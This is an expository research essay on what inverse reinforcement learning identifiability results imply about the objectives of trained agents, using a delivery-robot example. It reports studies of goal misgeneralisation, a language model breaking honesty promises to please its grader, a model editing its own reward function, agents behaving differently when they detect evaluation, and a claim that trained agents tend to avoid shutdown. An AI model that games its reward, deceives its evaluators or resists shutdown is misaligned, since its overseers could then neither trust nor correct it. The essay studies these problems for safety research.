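# What inverse reinforcement learning identifiability results say about the objectives of trained agents

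## The reward an observer infers and the objective a trained agent acquires

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act from a numerical reward that scores what it does. Developers choose the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more of it. The result is a policy, a rule for acting. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer watches an agent act and looks for a reward function that would explain its behaviour. The identifiability theorems of IRL describe which reward functions an observer could not tell apart, however much behaviour they saw.

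Those theorems are also useful for studying trained agents. Developers already know the reward, since they wrote it, but they want to know what the agent will pursue in situations that training didn't include. Whether it will pursue the reward, as is commonly assumed, depends partly on how many other objectives would have fit the same behaviour in training. IRL theorists have studied a closely related question for a quarter of a century.

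### The decision problem

Researchers state both problems in terms of a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice under chance. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, dynamics, a reward function and a discount rate. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. The *reward function* R(s, a, s') assigns a number to each move from state s, by action a, to next state s'. The *discount rate* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. The *training reward* is the reward function that developers use to train an agent.

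A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function V(s) is the discounted reward that an agent following π can expect from state s onward. Its Q-function Q(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The best achievable Q-function satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\star(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^\star(s',a')\right]$$

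The average is over next states, weighted by the dynamics. An action is optimal in a state if no other action there has a higher $Q^\star$, and an optimal policy takes only optimal actions in every state. A policy can therefore collect as much reward as any other and still not be optimal, if it would take a suboptimal action in a state that it never visits.

### A delivery robot

To illustrate these quantities, suppose a delivery robot starts each episode at a shelf or a door, with equal probability, and the two tasks are separate. At the shelf, it can reach for a parcel, which succeeds with probability 0.8 and gives a reward of 1 on success and 0 on failure, or it can wait, which gives 0.5. Either choice ends the episode. At the door, it can drop the parcel, which gives 1 and ends the episode, or continue into a corridor, which gives 0. The only action in the corridor is delivery, which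 gives 2 and ends the episode. The discount rate is 0.9.

| State | Action | What follows | Reward | $Q^\star$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | Reach | Parcel (probability 0.8) or no parcel (0.2); end | 1 or 0 | 0.8 |
| Shelf | Wait | End | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Door | Drop now | End | 1 | 1 |
| Door | Carry on | Corridor | 0 | 1.8 |
| Corridor | Deliver | End | 2 | 2 |

The optimal choices are to reach (0.8 against 0.5) and to carry on (0.9 × 2 = 1.8 against 1). A robot that makes both has an expected return of 1.3 per episode, the average of 0.8 and 1.8.

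Many writers define reward on states and actions only, which here means replacing the rewards for the two outcomes of a reach with their average, 0.8. Skalse and Abate note that the two forms are equivalent only under one particular set of dynamics. The 0.8 combines the reward the developers assign to a parcel with how often the gripper works.

### Rules that connect reward to behaviour

An observer needs a *behavioural model* to infer a policy from a reward or a reward from a policy. This is an assumed rule for which policy an agent with a given reward function will follow. The IRL literature mostly uses three such rules. The simplest is optimality, under which the robot always reaches and always carries on.

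The second rule allows for mistakes. A *Boltzmann policy* takes better actions more often, with probabilities given by a softmax of their values:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^\star(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^\star(s,a')\right)}$$

The parameter β sets how strongly the policy favours the better action. With β = 1, the robot reaches in 57% of its visits to the shelf and carries on in 69% of its visits to the door. With β = 5, these percentages rise to 82% and 98%. They are higher at the door because the gap between the two actions is larger there (0.8, compared with 0.3 at the shelf).

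Maximum causal entropy is the third rule. Here the agent maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by a number α, for keeping its choices random, where entropy is the measure of randomness. The resulting policy is again a softmax, now with sharpness 1/α, but of a "soft" Q-function in which a smooth stand-in replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation:

$$Q^{\mathrm{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q^{\mathrm{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha\right)\right]$$

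For the robot, the second and third rules agree when β = 1/α because it has no real choice to make after the first. If it did, the rules would differ. For example, if the corridor had two delivery doors, each with a reward of 2, the soft value of carrying on with α = 1 would rise from 1.8 to about 2.42, because it includes a bonus for being able to choose either door, while the ordinary value would stay at 1.8.

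The same choice probabilities can also come from an agent that has no preference for randomness. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the maximum-entropy agent is statistically indistinguishable from such an agent, taken from the econometric literature on dynamic discrete choice. This second agent always picks the best option, but at each step the payoff of each option includes a random shock that the agent sees and the observer does not. With shocks of the right distribution and scale, both agents produce the same probabilities for every trajectory. So an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone why an agent sometimes takes the worse action, apart from any uncertainty about its reward.

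### From behaviour back to reward

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the classic form of the inverse problem, which is to extract the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell had two uses in mind. One was teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations, which is useful when nobody can write the reward by hand. For driving, for example, a programmer would have to list red lights, pavements, pedestrians and everything else that matters, and give each a weight (*Learning from humans*, The Gradient). The other use was finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

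Different errors are acceptable for these uses. Skalse and Abate point out that a wrong reward can be good enough for imitating a demonstrator if it leads to the right behaviour, but not for learning the demonstrator's motives. Judging what a trained agent pursues requires learning its motives, so a wrong reward is not good enough there either, even if it leads to the right behaviour.

If the reward function is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same reward and is therefore optimal, so the zero reward is consistent with any behaviour an observer might see. More generally, a great many different reward functions make the same observed policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. They described the whole set of these functions mathematically and proposed heuristics for choosing among them, such as preferring a reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible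 from worse ones. Linear programming can then find a usable answer, but the preference comes from the analyst and adds no evidence about the agent.

Some rewards in the set are harder to dismiss than the zero reward. Suppose an observer sees the robot reach and carry on in every one of a million episodes. The training reward fits this behavior. So does a reward that matches the training reward at the shelf, gives 1 for entering the corridor, and gives 0 for a parcel, whether dropped or delivered. Under this corridor reward, carrying on is worth 1 and dropping is worth 0, so the robot behaves exactly as before. A third candidate gives 1 for the actions "reach" and "carry on", regardless of their outcomes, and 0 for everything else.

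In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell (1998) with observing that the reward is not identifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. The reward is now called *partially identifiable*, which means that even unlimited data determine it only up to a set of alternatives that fit equally well. For a given behavioural model, this set is called an *equivalence class*.

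The extent of the ambiguity depends on the behavioural model. If the robot follows a Boltzmann policy with β = 1, the observer can rule out the zero reward, because it predicts an even split between actions and the observer sees 57% and 69%. The observer can also rule out the corridor reward, because it predicts that the robot carries on 73% of the time. But a corridor bonus of 0.8 instead of 1 matches the observed behaviour exactly, so the observer again cannot tell whether the robot is after deliveries or corridors. Noisy behaviour gives information about the size of preferences that optimal behaviour does not, but it is not enough to identify a single reward.

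### What "the agent's objective" can mean

The reward used to train an agent is documented. The *learned objective* is the reward function, if any, that the trained agent pursues in its behaviour or internal computation. Researchers disagree about whether behaviour or internal computation should define it, and at least four definitions are in use.

The definition of a trained agent's objective that is closest to IRL is the *behavioural objective*, from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines it informally as the objective that an agent's behaviour appears to optimise, and more formally as "the objective recovered from perfect inverse reinforcement learning", an idea it credits to Leike and colleagues. It contrasts this with the *base objective*, the criterion by which the training algorithm selects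 among possible systems, and the *mesa-objective*, the criterion that a trained system itself uses to choose among outputs. In RL, the base objective is usually the expected return under the training reward. A system has a mesa-objective only if it runs an internal search for outputs that score well.

Hubinger and colleagues define the behavioural objective as "the" objective that perfect IRL recovers, but perfect IRL recovers a set of objectives. For the robot, that set includes deliveries, corridors and the bare script of two actions. They recognise part of this problem, conceding that under their definition a bottle cap arguably has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap, and that knowing this is useless. They therefore expect a behavioural objective to be meaningful mainly where there is an internal optimiser behind the behaviour. *IR$^3$* (2026) nonetheless applies the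 behavioural notion to language models trained on human feedback, using IRL to audit them with the aim of reconstructing the implicit objective that the training left in them.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use a weaker criterion in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They call a model's behaviour *consistent with a goal* in some setting if the behaviour there can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, without further tuning of the model. They note that several goals may meet this criterion at once. The model need not internally represent any of them or desire to pursue it. Different goals may also fit the behaviour in training and in a test. In one example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order while an expert bot led the way. When the experimenters swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully kept following it while accumulating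 negative reward. "Visit the spheres in order" and "follow the bot" both fit the training behaviour, but only the second fits the test behaviour.

Researchers call cases like this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent that performed well in training competently pursues an objective other than the training reward in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, a video-game agent ran past the coin it had learned to reach and continued to the end of the level. The paper also drew a parallel with IRL, noting that a problem similar to unidentifiability arises in ordinary RL when features of the environment are correlated with reward in training but not afterwards.

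Their definition tries to rule out the bottle cap. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, a record of states and actions. On the first, an agent with some reward function R produced it; on the second, a "device" did, a fixed policy d with no goal behind it. Each explanation is an average over possibilities, weighted by prior probabilities η:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\mathrm{dev}}(d)$$

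A policy counts as goal-directed in a new environment if the first number exceeds the second on average over the trajectories it produces there. If it also earns little of the training reward, it has misgeneralised. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate objective.

In this test, the robot has four possible deterministic policies (reach or wait, drop or carry on), so an even prior over devices gives the observed pair of choices a probability of one quarter. Suppose the only candidate objectives are the training reward and the corridor reward, with even odds, and that agents act optimally. Both objectives predict the observed choices with certainty, so the agent explanation is favoured by four to one. If the candidates are instead four equally likely rewards, each making a different policy uniquely optimal, the agent explanation also gives the choices a probability of one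 quarter, and the result is a tie even though the robot's behaviour is the same. Even in the first calculation, the two objectives remain equally probable after the data are observed. The test may therefore establish that a goal-directed explanation is better than none, given the priors, without helping to identify the goal.

The fourth definition concerns a policy's internal computation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. PlaNet, an agent that learns a model of its environment, is a fairly clear case. It generates many possible sequences of actions, uses one learned model to predict where each would lead and another to predict the reward along the way, and uses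 these predictions to refine its plan. If the reward model has learned a robust representation of some outcome, that outcome is a goal in this sense. Most RL policies don't have these separate models. Ngo and colleagues consider it an important open question whether a single network that maps observations to actions also plans implicitly.

Two delivery robots can behave identically in training but choose their actions differently. One looks up its action in a table with an entry for each place, such as reaching at the shelf and carrying on at the door. The other, a planner, simulates each option and picks the one that ends in a delivered parcel. On the three behavioural definitions they have the same objective or objectives, but on Ngo's definition only the planner has a goal. IRL theorems take policies as their data, so they apply directly to the behavioural definitions but cannot distinguish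 the table-based robot from the planner. The difference can still matter a great deal when circumstances change. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a system that computes its actions from an internal objective should then pursue that objective more robustly than the base objective. In their example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may go for the doors or for the red objects, and if it has an internal objective, that objective determines which.

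A base objective scores whole systems, while a mesa-objective scores a single system's outputs, so checking whether they are the same requires a common scale. Writing both as reward functions on transitions provides one, but this is a modelling assumption. A network's internal criterion could concern something else, such as features of its own representation of the world.

None of the four definitions is generally accepted. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both families, because behavioural measures depend on the assumptions of the chosen formal model of goals and agents, and probes of a network's internals depend on what its internal states mean. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still lists finding definitions of "goal" and "belief" that would let someone measure an AI system's goals as an open problem. For identifiability, the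 behavioural definition is workable if it refers to a set of objectives instead of a single one. These *compatible objectives* are all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training would be optimal.

### Whether the agent pursues reward at all

We can infer little from that set about which member, if any, training instils in the agent. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues against giving the training reward a privileged place just because the algorithm was maximising it. In policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms he has in mind, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. It changes the network after the agent has acted, and need not appear anywhere in what the network computes when choosing an action. Turner thinks it is better to treat reward as a schedule of reinforcement than as a statement of a goal.

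One objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward, and so ought to select for agents that want reward. Turner replies that the same reasoning supports other objectives equally well. If the agent gets reward only on reaching a goal state, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward equally selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. This applies the unidentifiability argument to the training process instead of an observer. The convergence theorems of RL guarantee that certain algorithms arrive at an optimal policy, but Turner says they require far more exploration than any agent in the real world could survive. The theorems would apply easily to the delivery robot, which has two choices, but they would guarantee only its policy, which fits both deliveries and corridors as the objective.

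Later disputes depend on how Turner defines his target, the *reward optimizer*. He uses the term for an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. If the delivery robot had a switch that made the reward counter register a delivery, a reward optimizer would flip it and leave the parcel. There was no switch in training, so a reward optimizer and a parcel deliverer would have behaved identically there.

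A language model that pursues its grader's approval likewise acts the same as one that pursues what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) changed what the model believed. The study fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents with opposite messages about what the grader rewards, then compared their behaviour. One task forced a choice between finishing the job and keeping an explicit promise of honesty. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 training run, before any safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%.

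That is strong evidence that RL can make a model more responsive to what it believes about its grader. It counts against any reading of Turner that says reward plays no part in the trained model's reasoning. But it does not show that the model is a reward optimizer in his sense. Højmark and colleagues define *reward-seeking* as sensitivity to beliefs about what the grader rewards, and say the measure does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs. A model could score high on this measure and still leave the switch alone.

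In a follow-up post, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner grants that he had overlooked that language models already know what reward is when RL begins, so training can reinforce thoughts about reward. He now rates direct reward optimisation as more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary RL will not produce it spontaneously, and cites an Anthropic experiment that nudged a model towards editing its own reward function, which it did in 8 of 33,000 trials. A commenter on the post proposed a middle position, that models such as o3 aim at "solving the task", in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, but not at the reward signal itself. This seems to fit the evidence so far best, and it adds another compatible objective that is neither the training reward nor a simple proxy for it.

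### The judgement to be made

To judge how much of the claim that an agent pursues its training reward is supported by evidence, an assessor first compares training with inference and fixes a model of how objectives produce behaviour. The assessor then lists the objectives compatible with the agent's behaviour under that model and checks whether the training algorithm treats equivalent rewards alike. The next step is to work out where the compatible objectives would lead to different behaviour under new dynamics or a new discount rate, and which training environments would rule some of them out. Finally, the assessor estimates which of the remaining objectives training is likely to produce and examines the trained agent for evidence of which one it acquired.

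## Setting up the comparison between inference and training

An observer doing IRL works with a single map, the behavioural model, from a demonstrator's true reward to a policy π. The observer tries to invert this map to infer the reward from π.

Training involves two maps, which meet at the same policy:

$$R_{\text{train}} \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{learning algorithm}\ }\; \pi \;\xleftarrow{\ \text{behavioural model}\ }\; R_{\text{learned}}$$

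The learning algorithm produces a policy from the training reward, an environment, a network and a random seed. The behavioural model maps the agent's learned objective, if it has one, to that same policy.

For a given policy, IRL theorems characterise the reward functions that the behavioural model maps to it. Gradient descent and exploration play no part in the theorems, so the set of these functions would be the same if a programmer had written the policy by hand. Like any other reward function, the training reward belongs to the set only if the policy is optimal for it.

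Suppose training stops early, when the delivery robot has rarely tried the corridor and still drops the parcel at the door. Its policy is then not optimal for the training reward, so that reward is not on the list. A reward that gives 1 instead of 2 for a corridor delivery is on the list, because carrying on is then worth only 0.9, less than the 1 for dropping the parcel at the door. An observer who assumed optimal behaviour would conclude that the robot places little value on corridor deliveries, although it was trained on a reward that gives 2 for them.

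### Compatible objectives

IRL theorists call the set of objectives compatible with a demonstrator's behavior the *feasible set*. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines it as every reward r for which the policy's expected return, $J^{\pi}(r)$, equals the best achievable return, $J^{*}(r)$. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives a version for trained agents, which contains the reward functions for which the trained agent's action in each state visited in training has the highest expected reward. In the video game with the coin, this set contains rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

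Both definitions allow ties, so the zero reward qualifies. The equivalence classes in the IRL theorems are often smaller, because the theorems need a behavioural model that returns exactly one policy for each reward. For optimal agents, Skalse and Abate get such a model by assuming the agent takes each optimal action with equal probability. A robot with the zero reward would then wait at the shelf half the time, and an observer who never saw it wait could rule that reward out. Since nobody knows how a trained agent would break ties, the larger set is safer to use.

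Training also rarely reaches an exact optimum, and a strict membership test doesn't distinguish a policy that is nearly optimal for a reward from one that is far from optimal. Lazzati and colleagues therefore measure the shortfall $J^{*}(r) - J^{\pi}(r)$. Their example is a person who chooses a muffin over cake and soup. The choice isn't optimal if the cake has a reward of 1 and the muffin has a reward of 0.99 or 0, but the shortfall is much smaller with 0.99. For the robot that always drops the parcel at the door, the training reward has a shortfall of 0.4 per episode. For a robot that always reaches the door and drops the parcel on only 1% of its visits there, the shortfall is 0.004.

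An assessor can use this measure to admit every reward with a shortfall below some tolerance. This readmits the training reward for the nearly optimal robot, but it also admits the corridor reward, whose shortfall is 0.005. The assessor must also put the rewards on a common scale, because otherwise any reward function will pass when multiplied by a small enough number.

### Matching the parts

| Part | Inference | Training |
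|---|---|---|
| True reward | The demonstrator's unknown reward | The learned objective, if there is one |
| Data source | The demonstrator's policy, or samples from it | The trained agent's behaviour in the training environments |
| Behavioural model | Assumed rule from the demonstrator's reward to its policy | Assumed rule from the learned objective to the agent's policy |
| Ambiguity | Rewards that would produce the same data | Compatible objectives |
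| Use of the answer | Imitating the demonstrator, computing a policy or learning its motives | Predicting what the agent will do in deployment |

The match is imperfect in three respects. First, IRL assumes that a true reward exists, whereas a trained agent may not have learned any objective. Finding objectives compatible with its behavior is not evidence that it has one, because every policy is compatible with at least the zero reward.

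The training reward has no counterpart in inference. Developers know this reward, and it helped to cause the policy, but it may not be the objective the agent learned. Knowing it is surely relevant to guessing the learned objective, but how relevant depends on the learning algorithm, which the theorems leave out.

Finally, an IRL algorithm chooses among the compatible rewards using a rule its designer wrote down, such as Ng and Russell's heuristics. In training, nobody states such a rule, and any selection is a by-product of the optimiser, the network and the data.

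According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), identifiability results typically assume that the agent's behaviour is stationary and optimal, and that its policy doesn't depend on how the data are collected. An agent that can recognise an evaluation may violate the last assumption. If a light on the robot's camera showed when the developers were recording, the recordings would reveal only the robot's policy with the light on.

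Unlike observers of people or animals, developers can query their agent as often as they like, but for a large system they still could not compute the whole compatible set, only reason about it. Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the feasible set can require at least as many queries to the policy as there are states, even when the dynamics and rewards have a simple linear structure. In their construction, every state offers the same two actions. The reward is the same number θ for the first action in every state and 0 for the other. If the agent always takes the first action, any θ from 0 to 1 fits. If it takes the other action in a single state, only θ = 0 fits, and finding that state may require checking all of them.

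### When ambiguity does no harm

An assessor seldom needs to know the exact objective. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, provide a test for when a set of candidates is good enough. They treat the data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate. Two rewards belong to the same equivalence class if f returns the same data for both. They treat the intended use as another function, g, which takes a reward and returns whatever the user wants to compute. The ambiguity of the data is harmless for that use exactly when, for every pair of rewards,

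$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

In other words, every member of a class must give the same result.

The same data can pass this test for one use and fail it for another. Suppose the developers never observe the robot's choices, but a person ranks complete episodes from best to worst without errors. Under the training reward, a corridor delivery comes first, then a parcel from the shelf tied with a parcel dropped at the door, then waiting, then a failed reach. Raising the reward for waiting from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves this ranking unchanged, so the data are enough to rank episodes. But waiting is now better than reaching, which has an expected reward of 0.8, so the optimal policy changes. The data aren't enough to compute an optimal policy because the ranking doesn't determine whether an 80% chance of a parcel is better than waiting.

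For a trained agent, let f be its behaviour in training and g its behaviour in deployment. If the two environments are identical and the agent acts optimally, any two rewards with the same optimal actions in training also have the same optimal actions in deployment. The ambiguity is then harmless, because we can predict what the robot will do in deployment without knowing whether its objective is about deliveries or corridors.

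Suppose that in deployment the delivery hatch at the end of the corridor has jammed, so a parcel taken there goes undelivered. Under the training reward, carrying on is then worth 0 and dropping the parcel at the door is worth 1, so the robot should drop it. Under the corridor reward, the jam changes nothing, so the robot should carry on. The two rewards agree on f but disagree on g, which makes the ambiguity harmful for this use.

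Noisier behaviour doesn't remove the problem. The corridor bonus of 0.8 matches the training reward exactly under a Boltzmann policy with β = 1, but when the hatch is jammed, a robot with the training reward enters the corridor 27% of the time and a robot with the corridor bonus enters it 69% of the time. Skalse and colleagues add that no guarantee is possible if the two environments differ greatly in which states an agent can reach. In that case, they say, the reward that an IRL algorithm infers for the new states depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some answers over others that fit equally well.

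The identifiability results also show that anything computed from a data source is at least as ambiguous as the source. Success rates, learning curves and average returns all summarise behaviour in training. If the full record of that behaviour can't distinguish an objective about deliveries from one about corridors, these summaries can't either, however good the numbers are.

The test takes the agent's beliefs about its environment as given. A robot that wants to deliver parcels but hasn't learned that the hatch is jammed will also walk into the corridor. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) extend partial identifiability to an agent's world model, which covers both how it thinks its environment works and where it expects reward. They aim to find the set of actions an agent might take in a new situation, given what its observed behaviour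 doesn't determine, and this set matters more to an assessor than the list of objectives.

One result in this framework is easy to misapply to training. Skalse and Abate represent an algorithm's inductive bias as a rule that takes the data and returns one of the rewards that fit it. They prove that no such rule can make a harmful ambiguity harmless. The rule depends only on the data, so it returns the same reward for any two true rewards that produce the same data. If those two rewards require different results, the result is wrong for at least one of them.

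Inductive bias still matters in training. The theorem requires a rule that succeeds for every possible true reward, while the robot's developers need the right result in only one case. A learning algorithm that always settled on deliveries instead of corridors would give them that result, but it would be a bad IRL algorithm because it would infer the wrong reward for any demonstrator who liked corridors.

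### A lemma about misgeneralisation

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this kind of ambiguity as a result about training. The paper is mainly about how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe, but the result it builds on is general.

They describe the environment with a causal model, so a change in circumstances is a change to the distribution of some of its variables. Training covers a set S of these distributions. They define an agent as a map from distributions to policies, which returns the policy the agent would follow under any given change in circumstances. An agent is *robustly capable* if the policy it returns for each distribution is optimal on that distribution. A *training strategy* consists of a training objective U, a procedure for sampling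 data, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent into a trained one.

The result uses two definitions. There is *goal-environment ambiguity* between U and another objective Ũ if they have the same set of optimal policies on every distribution in S. Ũ is *substantially divergent* from U if, on some distribution, every policy optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U. Friedl and colleagues do not quantify "very".

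The delivery and corridor objectives in the robot example meet both conditions. When the hatch works, reaching and carrying on are the only optimal choices under both objectives. When the hatch is jammed, every policy that is optimal for the corridor reward enters the corridor and has an expected return of 0.4 per episode under the training reward, although 0.9 is possible.

Lemma 1 concerns a training strategy that may output any agent that is robustly capable on S with respect to U. If the environment is ambiguous on S between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the strategy may output an agent that misgeneralises, pursuing Ũ on new distributions. The proof is short:

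1. Take an agent that is optimal for Ũ on every distribution, inside and outside training.
2. On each training distribution, its policy is optimal for Ũ, and therefore also optimal for U, by ambiguity. So the agent is robustly capable in training with respect to U.
3. The strategy may output any such agent, so it may output this one.
4. By substantial divergence, there is a distribution on which this agent's policy is very suboptimal for U. It must lie outside S, because on S the agent is optimal for U.

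The agent in the proof understands its new circumstances and acts competently in them, like the robot that enters the corridor even though it knows the hatch has jammed.

Step 2 uses only half of the ambiguity condition, that every policy optimal for Ũ is also optimal for U. If the corridor had two equally good delivery doors, an objective that counted only deliveries through the left one would have fewer optimal policies than the training reward. It wouldn't meet the definition of ambiguity, but the proof would still work. The zero reward can't serve as Ũ because, although it is compatible with anything the robot does, most of its optimal policies would have done badly in training.

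*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses this one-way condition and relaxes the lemma's other requirement, that training be perfectly ambiguous and perfectly optimised. The paper scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, and supposes that a fraction α of training situations separates the intended goal from a proxy. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere can lose at most α in expected return. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at that agent. For the robot, if the hatch jams in one training episode in a thousand, a corridor-seeker loses an average of 0.0005 per episode, out of a best possible return of about 1.3, and a loss that small would go undetected in most training runs.

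Both papers conclude that training *may* produce a misgeneralising agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they characterise a possibility and do not model inductive bias. Friedl and colleagues' lemma relies mostly on the premise that the strategy could output any capable agent, which they call *indifference*. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, the algorithm may output either, so indifference is partly a matter of the developers' ignorance. The proof also requires only that the misgeneralising agent exist as a mathematical map from distributions to policies. It doesn't show that a particular network could represent such an agent or that gradient descent would find it.

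If the developers had good reason to think that their algorithm favours deliveries over corridors, the premise would be false and the lemma would not apply. So anyone who claims that good performance in training guarantees the right goal has to point to something other than performance, because the agents in question all perform equally well.

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to honesty. In one example, developers train a model to judge whether code is correct, using labels from an engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The objectives "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would say" have the same optimal policies in training, but their optimal policies differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch. Training may therefore produce a model that predicts the engineer's verdict.

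Their companion result covers an engineer who makes predictable mistakes during training. Every robustly capable model then learns to reproduce those mistakes. This conclusion is stronger because only one of the two objectives now fits the feedback.

### Two errors in translation

The true reward in IRL corresponds to a trained agent's learned objective, not its training reward. If the behavioural model is correct, the true reward is certain to be among those that fit the data, because it generated them. An IRL algorithm can therefore recover it up to equivalence. Skalse and Abate show, for example, that a reward inferred from a Boltzmann policy ranks all policies in the same environment just as the true reward does. It would be a mistake to read this as a guarantee that the agent pursues something equivalent to its training reward, because the reward in the theorem is the one the agent acts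 on. The training reward reached the policy by the other map and need not even be compatible with that policy, as the example of the robot that stopped learning early shows.

Another danger of this error is that even a correct claim that an agent pursues its training reward may not be reassuring. In the code example, training scored the model on its agreement with the engineer, so the model that predicts the engineer's verdict is the one that pursues its training reward. The developers wanted the model that reports the truth instead.

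The other error is to treat compatibility as likelihood. A list of objectives that fit the robot's behaviour doesn't show which are probable. Krakovna and Kramar first define the set of compatible goals, then separately assume, for simplicity, that training draws a goal from it uniformly at random. Their theorem that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown depends on that assumption.

Even a uniform draw isn't neutral, because the result depends on the range of rewards. Consider rewards that match the training reward at the shelf and give 1 for dropping the parcel at the door, c for entering the corridor and d for a delivery there. Carrying on is optimal in training whenever c + 0.9d is greater than 1, and with the hatch jammed the robot still enters the corridor if c is greater than 1. If c and d are uniform between 0 and 2, it does so under 58% of the compatible rewards. If c can go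 up to 10, the figure is 93%, and if c can go no higher than 1, it is zero. The robot behaves the same way in training in all three cases, so its training behaviour is no reason to prefer one range to another.

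## Working out which objectives fit the trained behaviour

Infinitely many rewards fit any policy, so an assessor can't list them all. The assessor can instead start with one reward that fits and work out which changes to it would leave the agent's behaviour the same. Skalse and colleagues show that, under the standard behavioural models, a few kinds of change are enough to produce every other reward that fits.

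### Changes that leave behaviour as it was

*Successor redistribution* changes the rewards across an action's possible next states while keeping their expected value. Two rewards differ by it if, for every state s and action a,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R_2(s,a,s')\right] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R_1(s,a,s')\right].$$

The Bellman equation uses the reward only through its average over next states, so changing the reward without changing this average leaves the Q-function the same, along with any policy computed from it. The delivery robot's reach succeeds with probability 0.8, so a reward of 0 for a parcel and 4 for a miss averages 0.8, the same as the training reward. A robot with this second reward would reach just as often, but only because it can't miss without reaching. Transitions with probability zero don't affect the average, so their rewards can take any value.

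*Potential shaping* adds a term that depends on where a move starts and ends:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here Φ is any function of states that is zero at terminal states. Over an episode the added terms cancel in pairs. When the agent enters a state s' it gains γΦ(s'), and when it leaves one step later it loses Φ(s'), which discounting reduces to the same amount. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The return of every path from a state s therefore falls by Φ(s), and so does every Q-value in s, which leaves the comparison between actions there unchanged.

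Suppose Φ is 2 in the corridor and 0 everywhere else. Carrying on then gives 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and delivery gives 2 − 2 = 0. The reward has moved from delivering the parcel to entering the corridor. Setting Φ(door) = 1 as well subtracts 1 from the rewards for both actions at the door, so carrying on gives 0.8 and dropping gives 0. This is the corridor bonus that matched the training reward exactly under a Boltzmann policy. Shaping can also turn gains into losses. With Φ(shelf) = 0.8, waiting gives −0.3 and reaching gives 0 on average, so the robot's behaviour can't show whether it reaches to gain something or to avoid losing something.

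An *optimality-preserving transformation* is any change that leaves the set of optimal actions in every state as it was. Skalse and colleagues define it by the existence of a function ψ of states such that, for every s and a,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\psi(s')\right] \le \psi(s),$$

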